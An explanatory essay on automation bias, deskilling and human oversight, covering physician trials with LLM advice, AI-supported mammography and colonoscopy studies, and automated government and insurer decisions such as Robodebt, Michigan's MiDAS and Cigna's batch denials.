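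A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy. It gave 72 physicians trained in using AI recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each recommendation, a rating from three other language models and a coloured traffic light. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the true gain could be anything from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

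The warnings helped because other models could detect many of the errors that the researchers had planted. They may help less with errors that arise naturally, since different language models can make the same mistakes. A doctor who learns to wait for a red light may also stop checking when the light is green, which would be automation bias towards the warning system.

### Good advice that doctors did not use

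In another experiment, doctors gained little from a system that outperformed them. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors difficult written cases. All of them could use conventional references, and half could also use GPT-4. The typical score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 scored 92% when the researchers ran it on the same cases themselves.

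Goh and colleagues suggest that doctors may have asked poor questions, stuck to their first impressions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them, but they did not test these explanations. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023) provides more direct evidence. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave professional radiologists AI predictions about chest X-rays, but this did not improve diagnoses on average. The researchers compared the radiologists' estimates before and after seeing the predictions with what the evidence warranted. They found that the radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own, which they called "automation neglect".

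Doctors do sometimes benefit from good advice. NEJM Clinician reports a later trial in which 92 physicians worked through five complex cases based on real patients, this time choosing tests and treatments. Those with GPT-4 did significantly better than those with conventional references alone. Doctors often fail to tell good advice from bad, so the same person can accept an error and later reject a correct answer. These trials do not support the view that doctors simply obey machines. Telling everyone to be more sceptical would lead doctors to accept fewer errors but reject more correct answers.

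### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence that delegation can help comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in routine breast screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram, and most show no cancer. In the AI group, software sorted the examinations by risk, sent high-risk ones to two radiologists and the rest to one, and advised the radiologists as they read (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). The screening programme had therefore delegated to software the decision about which women got a second reader.

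The researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this arrangement or to standard double reading. Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and their reading workload was 44% lower. This matters because, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, screening programmes are short of radiologists.

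Those figures did not show whether radiologists were overlooking cancers that the software had rated low-risk. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* by counting interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening appointment. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The trial aimed to show that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse, and it did. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% fall in interval cancers with AI to an 18% rise.

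Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* described the result as "Fewer missed cancer cases". That is too strong if it refers to interval cancers, because the 12% fall in those was not statistically significant. Sensitivity did rise significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5%, with no increase in false alarms. But sensitivity also rises if screening finds more cancers that would never have caused harm. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, thinks the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The MASAI trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so the benefit is still uncertain.

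MASAI does not rule out automation bias. Its radiologists may well have overlooked some cancers because the software did. But the software's errors were rare enough, and its help good enough, that women in the AI group were no worse off and probably better off. The eye-tracking experiment doesn't conflict with this result, because it deliberately used cases the software had got wrong. MASAI's organisers kept effective control of what they had delegated by following women who had received a clear result and comparing them with a group that had two human readers. A hospital that starts using the software without such a study will not have that comparison.

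### Deskilling and Bainbridge's argument

Automation bias affects what people do while a machine is helping them. Deskilling is the loss of the ability to do a task unaided after relying on a system for it. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) also applies the term to people who never acquire the skill because a system did the work while they were supposed to be learning.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why loss of skill matters in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper on industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate a process partly because they consider the human operator unreliable. They can't automate everything, so they leave her to watch the machinery and take over when it fails. But an operator who no longer runs the process by hand gradually loses the skill to do so. She also loses her sense of what the process is doing at a given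 moment, and has to work that out first when she takes over. Because she takes over only when something has gone wrong, she needs more skill than usual at that point.

Monitoring the computer is no easier. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a motivated person can't effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. If the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, she is also poorly placed to judge whether those decisions are correct.

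Bainbridge also saw that the problem could stay hidden for a generation, because the first people to supervise an automated plant had already learned to run it by hand. Their successors would not have that experience. The most reliable systems may need the most training, because they give people the least practice. She proposed letting operators take manual control for a short time on every shift, or practise on simulators.

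Her argument applies only where someone must eventually take over. Calculators have weakened people's mental arithmetic, but someone whose calculator fails can usually find another. Buijsman and colleagues see no problem if a programmer becomes worse at writing code alone but produces better code with AI. They worry more about people who are supposed to judge a system's output, because recognizing that a task has been done badly takes the same skill as doing it.

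Evidence of deskilling predates current AI systems. Buijsman and colleagues cite a study in which auditors who had mainly worked with audit-support software did worse on audit tasks than others with similar experience. In another study, financial professionals reported knowing less about their customers and about how to do tasks unaided as they relied more on decision software. In the first study, employers may have chosen the software for auditors who were already weaker, and the second relies on self-reports. A before-and-after measurement of what the same doctors found avoids both problems.

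### The Polish colonoscopy study

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Her adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one. Doctors use it to measure quality because patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Detection software draws a box on the screen around anything that looks like a growth. In one randomised trial with 685 patients, the software raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%.

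Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how endoscopists who had become used to detection software performed without it. They compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before four Polish centres introduced the software with unaided ones from the three months after. The same 19 experienced endoscopists performed all of them.

| | Unaided colonoscopies | At least one adenoma found | Detection rate |
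|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |

The rate fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points). A decline remained after the researchers adjusted for other recorded factors.

This was an observational study without random assignment. As Sánchez points out, the patients might have differed between the two periods, or detection might have changed with the season or for some other reason. A comparison group of endoscopists who never had the software would have helped rule this out. Three months is also very little time for people who have done thousands of these examinations to forget how. They may instead have looked less carefully, because they were used to being prompted or because they regarded unaided examinations as less thorough. Lost skill and inattention are both bad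 for patients, but inattention should be easier to reverse.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) looked for a more lasting loss of skill. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured how often the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which is easier to record than an adenoma because it does not require laboratory analysis.

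| Endoscopists | Before | With the software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped inexperienced endoscopists while they used it. After its removal, neither group differed significantly from its starting level. Six endoscopists got worse, five got better and two stayed the same, about what one would expect if the software had no lasting effect. The inexperienced endoscopists appeared to keep a gain, but it disappeared when the researchers accounted for who had performed each colonoscopy. The three who had found the fewest polyps at the start did very few colonoscopies in the final phase, which raised the group's average.

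Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. The Polish endoscopists were using the software for some patients and not for others, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. The effect seen in Poland might therefore come from a temporary habit that fades once the software is gone. That would make permanent loss of skill less of a worry, but most hospitals that buy the software will resemble the Polish centres, with staff who use it every day and only occasionally have to manage without it.

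Another possible explanation for the Norwegian result is that experienced endoscopists never relied on the software, which hadn't helped them find more polyps. The study also had limited power to detect a small loss of skill. Its estimate for experienced endoscopists is compatible with a fall of up to about a quarter in the odds of finding a polyp, and the three inexperienced endoscopists performed only 56 colonoscopies in total in the final phase. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection rates held steady after the software was introduced, though doctors may have improved for other reasons during that time.

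### Learning with AI help

Randomised experiments provide clearer evidence about people who have yet to learn a skill. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Some classes practised mathematics with only their books and notes, while others could also use one of two chatbots built on GPT-4. The first worked like ordinary ChatGPT. The researchers set up the second as a tutor, with teachers' advice on common mistakes and instructions to offer hints without revealing the answer.

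Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than those without AI, and pupils with the tutor did 127% better. Everyone then took an exam without AI. Compared with pupils who had practised without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower and did not realise that they had learned less, while those who had used the tutor scored about the same. The tutor's design avoided the harm, but the practice results overstated how much pupils had learned with either chatbot.

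The same can happen to adults. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a software library they had not used before. Half had an AI assistant. In a quiz immediately afterwards, the programmers with the assistant scored 50% on average, and those without it scored 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a programmer needs to check an AI's work. Programmers with the assistant finished about two minutes faster on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers worked at Anthropic, which sells an AI coding assistant, so they had no commercial reason to look for this result.

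Programmers who asked the assistant to explain ideas did better in the quiz than those who had it write everything. This fits the result with the Turkish tutor, but the programmers chose for themselves how to use the assistant, and the more capable or curious ones may have been those who asked for explanations. They also took the quiz only once, on the same day, so it can't show whether they would have caught up with more practice.

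Not all AI help slows learning. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that endoscopists who had trained with detection software later performed better colonoscopies than those who had trained conventionally. The study was retrospective and covered only six endoscopists, so it is much weaker evidence than the experiments. The kind of help may still make a difference. A box around a polyp shows a beginner what to look for, but she still has to decide what it is. When a chatbot solves an equation, the pupil only has to copy down the solution.

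## Reversed burden of proof: automated debts and fraud findings

Hospitals usually have a doctor review the software's output before it affects a patient, though the doctor may check it badly. Some benefit agencies have removed the official who would do this, leaving the person who gets the bill to find any mistake. That person then depends on contestability, the practical chance to challenge a decision and have it corrected. This requires a right of appeal, but the person must also hear about the decision in time, understand how the agency reached it, have evidence against it, and reach someone with the power to change it.

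The *Report* (2023) of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry into an Australian debt-collection system, similarly recommends that any government that automates decisions provide a clear path to review, explain the process in plain language, and give independent experts access to the rules and algorithms. Experts need that access because someone with one wrong bill can't tell whether a clerk mistyped a figure or a formula produced thousands of wrong bills.

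Normally, whoever claims a debt has to prove it. An agency reverses this burden of proof when it treats its own calculation as correct unless the recipient disproves it. This can be fair when the person has the evidence and the agency does not, as when a tax office asks a taxpayer for the receipt for a business expense. Reversing the burden is much harder to defend when no official has checked the calculation and the recipient no longer has the records.

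### Income averaging

Australia sets unemployment and student benefits by the fortnight, and recipients report their earnings for each one. Tax records give total earnings over a longer period, often a year. From July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services ran a system that Australians came to call Robodebt. It divided the total from the tax records evenly between the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

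Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and spends the second half on benefit with no earnings. She correctly reports an income of zero. Suppose also that she may earn $150 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and loses 50 cents for each dollar above that:

benefit reduction = 50% × (fortnightly income − $150)

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
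|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $2,000 | $0 |
| Income after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Correct benefit reduction | (no benefit paid) | $0 |
| Reduction after averaging | (no benefit paid) | $425 |

Averaging spreads her $26,000 over 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden $1,000 in each fortnight she was on benefit. The software calculates that the agency overpaid her by $425 in each of those 13 fortnights, a total debt of $5,525, although she owes nothing.

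The method gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. But many people on benefits have casual or part-time jobs, or work for only part of the year. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the judgment that approved a first settlement for Robodebt's victims, Murphy (2021) considered that this should have been obvious to the minister and senior officials in charge.

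### From a mismatch to a debt

Before Robodebt, a mismatch with the tax records was a reason to investigate. Staff asked the recipient for payslips, or used their legal powers to get the figures from employers and banks. *Robo-Debt Illegality* (Carney, 2018) reports that only 7% of mismatches led to a debt. Some of the other 93% may also have involved overpayments, because staff examined only about 20,000 files for each year. But the Royal Commission thought staff had probably already found most of the overpayments in those files, according to extracts published by the lobby group Self-Employed Australia.

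Before Robodebt, a guideline quoted on the law blog barnoldlaw (2018) allowed averaging as a last resort but still required evidence before staff raised a debt. Robodebt dropped that requirement. The system automatically sent the recipient a letter asking her to confirm or update her income by a deadline. If she did not reply, or her documents did not explain the difference, the software treated her as having earned the average in every fortnight and issued a debt. The government then took money from her later benefits, tax refund or bank account, and sometimes used private debt collectors.

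Replying was often difficult. Some debts went back to 2010, and Carney notes that many former employers had closed or would not help. Many recipients paid because they feared they had done something wrong and assumed that the agency knew what it was doing. Others never learned of the claim. According to Victoria Legal Aid, which ran Deanna Amato's court case, the department sent letters about a $2,754 debt to an old address, added a penalty when she did not answer, and seized her tax refund. The penalty assumed that she had failed to report a change in income, although the only evidence of a change was the average.

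Carney argued that the agency had never been free to shift the burden of proof. Under Australian law, a debt exists only if the recipient got more than she was entitled to, and her entitlement depends on what she earned in each fortnight. An average doesn't show her fortnightly earnings unless her pay was constant. He also pointed to a 1984 Federal Court ruling that there is no debt if the agency lacks sufficient evidence, so a recipient's silence could not create one. The government eventually conceded that it had no proper legal basis for debts that rested on averaging alone.

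By then it had claimed at least $1.763 billion in such debts from about 433,000 people, roughly $4,100 each, and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. The matching found some real overpayments. Of the 648,000 people in the class action, about 202,000 got no money from the first settlement, largely because their debts rested on payslips, bank statements and other records they had supplied. Tax data was a reasonable way to decide whom to ask, but it didn't reliably show what they owed.

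### Warnings before and after the launch

The Department of Human Services outlined the scheme in an internal minute in June 2014, according to the legal magazine LSJ. Late that year the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, consulted its lawyers. They were concerned that averaging might not comply with the law, and policy staff added that the resulting debts might be wrong. In February 2015 officials told the responsible ministers in writing that the law would have to change.

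*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) quotes at length the Royal Commission's findings on what happened next. Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat" and wanted savings for the budget. He agreed that officials should develop the proposal and work on the necessary changes to the law. Less than two weeks later, the draft for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and stated that no legislation was needed. The proposal was part of a package that the government expected to save $1.7 billion over five years. The Royal Commission found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he knew the plan still involved averaging and did not ask why the legal problem had disappeared.

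The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later examined the conduct of Morrison and five officials. It found that one official, Mark Withnell of Human Services, had intentionally misled officers of the other department while they were preparing the proposal, and that Morrison had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

By the end of 2016 the scheme was attracting heavy public criticism. The department paused it in January 2017 to fix problems with its introduction, but kept the averaging. Recipients were also starting to win appeals. The Canberra Times reports that Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled averaging unlawful in March 2017 and four more times that year. By Justice Murphy's count, about 29 tribunal decisions had rejected the method by the end of May.

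These rulings changed little beyond the individual cases and did not correct the formula. The department did not appeal. An appeal would have taken the question to a level where decisions are public. First-tier hearings were private and the tribunal did not publish the decisions, so a recipient with the same kind of debt could not learn that others had won. The few who succeeded also needed persistence, because there were up to two internal reviews before a hearing. In 2016–17 the tribunal received 4,354 debt cases of all kinds, 967 more than in the year before, although some disputes had yet to reach it.

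The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, could have challenged the whole scheme, but in April 2017 he concluded that it was operating consistently with the law. A year later, Carney criticised the Ombudsman's office for failing to press the legal question. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the office during its investigation, which helps explain the failure. Carney's criticism still has some force, since the office could have insisted on seeing the full legal reasoning, but officials were also working to keep it from finding out. The commission made its findings against Wilson and Withnell on the balance of probabilities and judged the admissible evidence too weak for criminal charges.

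Complaining in public was also risky. The Royal Commission found that Alan Tudge, the human services minister from 2016, had abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism. Catherine Holmes, who led the inquiry, was dismayed that none of four oversight bodies, including the Ombudsman's office and the tribunal, had hindered the scheme, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the Australian financial regulator APRA.

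The delay affected most of the people reviewed under the scheme. The Australian Government's response to the Royal Commission cites 220,439 reviews of recipients before 2017 and 928,751 in later phases, so about four-fifths of the reviews took place after the scheme's faults had become a public controversy.

### The end of Robodebt and the compensation

In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that parts of the averaging were unlawful. That November the government agreed to a court declaration that Amato's debt was invalid, and stopped raising debts based on averages alone. It cancelled the existing debts in 2020 and promised refunds. The class action brought a further $112 million in 2021.

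When Justice Murphy approved that settlement, he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and he thought a massive blunder more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then released thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had not seen. It concluded that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal", a phrase Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

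Two members of the class action used the new evidence to try to return to court. In June 2026 Justice Beach approved another $475 million in compensation. The claim now included misfeasance in public office, which means officials knowingly or recklessly exceeded their powers and harmed someone. Beach thought this allegation was stronger for the years after 2017 than for 2015, but the parties settled, so no court has tried it.

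People who paid the government more than they owed can take $1,750 without further evidence. Those who paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they paid, can take $1,000 if they show that the debt caused them a loss. Either group can ask for an individual assessment, which may pay much more. One claimant objected that victims again had to prove something from a period when they were least able to keep records. Beach considered requiring proof of loss proportionate because the second group's losses were not self-evident. But the settlement repeats some of Robodebt's demands, since people also had to register. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 did.

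Beach also wrote that there were many documented cases of deaths connected to the debts. The settlement allows people close to someone who died to claim if the debt materially contributed to the death and they developed a psychiatric illness as a result. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives October 2026 to March 2027 as the expected period for the fixed payments, and mid-2028 as the start of individually assessed payments.

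Several of the Royal Commission's recommendations address the failure of individual appeals to correct the system. The Commission wants the tribunal's successor to publish important first-tier decisions, and the agency to bring them to senior officials' attention. It also recommends a public body with the power to audit automated decisions. The government says it has accepted all the recommendations, though some only "in principle".

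### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, a risk-scoring model and a harsh reading of the law caused different kinds of harm, which accounts often conflate. The tax office paid parents an advance towards childcare and checked their claims later. From 2013 it used a statistical model to score applications for risk, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones by hand. For part of that time, one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The data protection authority found this discriminatory and fined the tax office in 2021. Amnesty International reported the same year that the officials were not told why an application had received a high risk score.

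The model influenced whom officials checked, but the amount a parent had to repay depended on the tax office's all-or-nothing reading of the law. A parent who could not prove that she had paid her full share of the childcare costs could lose the entire benefit for the year. For example, if she had received €10,000 and could not account for €300 of her own share, she might have to repay all €10,000. The country's highest court for such disputes upheld this reading until October 2019. Some cases began without the model, when fraud investigators stopped payments to whole groups of families who used a childcare agency that was under suspicion.

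The disproportionate rule would have exposed parents to financial ruin over small errors even if the model had been unbiased. Under a proportionate rule, the biased model would still have subjected some groups to more checks, but a family would not have had to pay €10,000 because a check found €300 missing. The combination was worse than either fault alone because the model directed more of the checks, and therefore more of the ruinous bills, at people without Dutch nationality.

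In March 2017 a legal adviser at the tax office warned in an internal memo that the office had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry blamed the tax office, the legislature and the courts, and the government offered each wronged parent at least €30,000. The cabinet resigned the following month.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

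Michigan's unemployment agency let software decide whether people had committed fraud. From October 2013, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) judged cases automatically and searched six years of earlier claims. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* reports that the state later acknowledged that no human had double-checked the system's conclusions and that the agency had automatically imposed large fines. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) puts the number of people wrongly accused by August 2015 at about 40,000.

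The best-known figure is an error rate of 93%, which Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) attributes to an initial state review of more than 50,000 potential fraud cases. But InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* specifies that the rate applied to findings no human had reviewed, so it can't be applied to all of the roughly 50,000 findings. By early 2017 the state had confirmed that more than 20,000 of them were false and was still checking others. Some of the people wrongly found to have committed fraud may still have been overpaid through an honest mistake, since fraud requires intent.

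In a 2017 settlement, the agency agreed to review every fraud case the computer had generated, give people proper notice of an accusation, and allow them time to respond. A separate class action, filed in 2015, led to a $20 million settlement in October 2022, which a judge approved in January 2024. The settlement covered only people whose pay or other assets the state had seized on or after 9 March 2015, according to an article in the AI Incident Database, so some with equally false findings did not qualify.

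| | Launch | Early documented warning | Halt | Redress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | July 2015 | Late 2014, in-house legal advice | November 2019 | Refunds from 2020, settlements in 2021 and 2026 |
| Dutch childcare benefits | 2013 (risk model) | March 2017, internal legal memo | October 2018 (nationality input), October 2019 (all-or-nothing rule) | Compensation offer in December 2020 |
| MiDAS | October 2013 | 2015, class action | August 2015 | Case reviews under a 2017 settlement, $20 million approved in January 2024 |

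### What the governments delegated

Robodebt is an awkward example of people ceding control to an algorithm, because the algorithm's main calculation was a simple division. Nobody needed special expertise to see what was wrong with it, and government lawyers raised the legal problem before the scheme began. Ministers wanted savings, and officials proposed income averaging as a way to get them. People also removed the legal warning from the Cabinet proposal and misled the Ombudsman. The people involved are responsible for these decisions, not the software.

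However, the department did delegate the judgement of whether the evidence in a particular case was good enough to claim money. An official with a student's payslips could see that he had worked only over the summer and close the file, whereas Robodebt could issue the debt without anyone checking the evidence.

Automation also removed a practical limit on how many people the policy could affect. At 20,000 files a year, staff would have needed more than fifty years to carry out the scheme's 1.15 million reviews. Hiring thousands of clerks to do the same division by hand would have cost much of what the government hoped to save, and some of them would probably have objected. The Royal Commission recommended better ways for frontline staff to give feedback, which suggests that they had concerns to report.

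Ministers and senior officials kept effective control of Robodebt throughout. They had the information they needed to see that it was wrong, and the department showed in January 2017 that it could pause the system. Recipients lost control, first over whether the agency believed the earnings they reported and then over their money. The formula was simple, but that helped them little because they seldom had the old payslips needed to disprove its results.

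The other two governments delegated different decisions. The Dutch government used a model to select whom to investigate, and officials and courts remained responsible for what happened next. Michigan gave its software the most authority by letting it make findings of fraud, which are judgements about what someone intended. A mismatch between two sets of records can't show that the claimant lied, only that one of the records is wrong.

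## Human review in name only

A 2017 settlement required Michigan's unemployment agency to review every fraud case its computer had generated. Such a rule protects people only if the reviewers can reject the computer's findings. Review is nominal when people formally approve decisions but rarely change them.

Human review in name only is easiest to recognise when the software makes many mistakes and people still approve everything. In 2022 Toronto used a program to predict when bacteria made its beaches unsafe, and city officials never overrode it. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for legislators, reports that beaches stayed open on 64% of the days when the water was unsafe.

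To reject the software's output in practice, a reviewer needs enough time to look at the case and information that does not come from the software, such as a patient's notes, to check the output against. She must be competent to judge that information and have the authority to change the result. Her employer must not penalise her for disagreeing, whether by dismissing her or by setting a target that she misses whenever she disagrees. Even with all of this, she may still defer to the software out of automation bias. Journalists, senators and courts have obtained some records of how doctors employed by American health insurers review denials, which makes it possible to see which of these conditions were missing.

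### Cigna's batches

In many American states, a doctor working for the insurer must review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 two news organisations, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, described how the insurer Cigna handled this review for tests and treatments that typically cost a few hundred dollars. Its PxDx system applies a fixed rule, checking each treatment against a list of the illnesses for which Cigna will cover it. According to former employees, mismatches went to company doctors, who signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One of these doctors said that signing 50 denials took about 10 seconds.

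Internal records gave an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, for more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022. One medical director alone denied 121,000 claims that January and February. The number of reviewers that an insurer needs follows from how long each claim takes:

reviewers = claims × minutes per claim ÷ minutes each reviewer works

Suppose a doctor spends eight hours a day on reviews and two months contain 40 working days. The table compares Cigna's average review time with three longer times, chosen for illustration.

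| Time per claim | Claims per doctor per day | Doctors needed for 300,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 24,000 | 1, for less than a third of her time |
| 2 minutes | 240 | 32 |
| 5 minutes | 96 | 79 |
| 10 minutes | 48 | 157 |

At Cigna's average speed, all 300,000 denials took about 100 hours. The director with 121,000 denials would have signed about 3,000 each working day, spending roughly an hour a day on them.

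Cigna was never likely to hire 157 doctors for this. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary review could cost a few hundred dollars per denial, so the company had paid many small claims. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list, expecting to deny over 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million. That was roughly $135 per denial, less than an ordinary review would have cost. Signing denials quickly made it profitable to refuse claims that Cigna would otherwise have paid.

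Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, said that it prevented payment for unneeded or even harmful care and that reviewing every rejection by hand would be inefficient. His argument is reasonable if the list is medically sound, because a doctor reading each file would seldom disagree with it. But it supports an openly automatic rule that outside doctors could inspect, not a letter with a doctor's signature telling the patient that a test was not medically necessary.

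Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received one such letter about a $350 blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. The second doctor had at least some of his records, so reviewers evidently don't always correct a wrong denial even when they have more information than the software. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial.

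Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It denied that PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them, but did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. It also pointed out that these reviews happen after treatment, so they don't deny anyone care. That is true of the treatment under review, but the patient still gets the bill. Patients have sued, and on 30 October 2026 they asked a federal court in California to let them represent a class of 3 million people, as Hoff reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026).

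### UnitedHealth and the length of a nursing-home stay

The PxDx reviewers lacked time and information. In the dispute over UnitedHealth's nH Predict, the main question is whether reviewers were free to disagree.

The software is used in Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers receive public money to cover older and disabled Americans. It compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with the records of six million other patients, then estimates how long she will need to stay in a nursing home. UnitedHealth bought the software's maker, naviHealth, in 2020, and naviHealth also works for other insurers.

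Ross and Herman (2023), reporters for the medical news site STAT, describe the case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, had hired naviHealth, whose software predicted a stay of 16.6 days. On the 17th day the insurer stopped paying, although Walter could not yet dress herself or use the bathroom without help. A doctor took part in the decision, but this doctor, a medical director at naviHealth, used the software's prediction as evidence that Walter had recovered and no longer qualified for coverage. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative".

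STAT later reported that naviHealth told case managers to keep stays within 3% of the predicted number of days, and then within 1%, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). When employees argued that a patient needed longer, the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm. For a stay of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. Managers could offset a longer stay with a shorter one if the target applied to an average over many patients, but they had almost no room for judgement if it applied to each patient, because nobody can forecast a recovery that precisely.

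Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. The table compares the main allegations in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) with what official bodies have established. The appeal figures come from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) that covers requests to 19 insurers in June 2024 for admission to skilled nursing facilities.

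| | Allegation | Official finding |
|---|---|---|
| Role of nH Predict | It replaces doctors' judgement in coverage decisions | None so far |
| Pressure on staff | Managers discipline or dismiss employees who depart from the prediction | Senate investigators documented ways in which insurers' employees may have faced pressure to follow software |
| Denials reversed on appeal | Over 90% | 95% overall, 97% for denials by naviHealth |
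| Denials appealed | About 0.2% | 18% |

The lawsuit's figure of 0.2% comes from a study of a different market, insurance bought under the Affordable Care Act. The share in Medicare Advantage is far higher, though still small. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, puts it at about 12% of the 3.2 million denials in 2023.

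The plaintiffs also treat the share of appealed denials that were reversed as the software's error rate, which is a mistake, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Of every 1,000 nursing-facility denials in the inspector general's data, patients or their doctors appealed 180, and insurers reversed 171. The other 820 were never appealed, so the share of all denials that would have been reversed on appeal could be anything from 17% to 99%. The figures also cover denials of admission, whereas much of the lawsuit is about when to end a stay, and they include all of naviHealth's denials, whatever part nH Predict played in them.

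Even so, the reversals cast serious doubt on the first review. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, reversed 99.7% of appealed denials. Healthcare Dive attributes the high overall rate largely to UnitedHealth, which received 42% of the appeals, but the figures imply that the other insurers together reversed about 92% of theirs. Some appeals may have supplied missing records, and an insurer may find it cheaper to give in than to argue, but the inspector general concluded that some patients had initially been refused care they needed. Whatever the causes, getting into a nursing facility after a denial depended mostly on whether someone appealed.

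*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating parts of its review. One tool cut the average review by six to ten minutes. Another increased denials in testing, which the company's minutes attributed to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. That explanation may be right. The report did not separate the effect of the software from that of company policy, so it does not show that the algorithm caused the whole increase.

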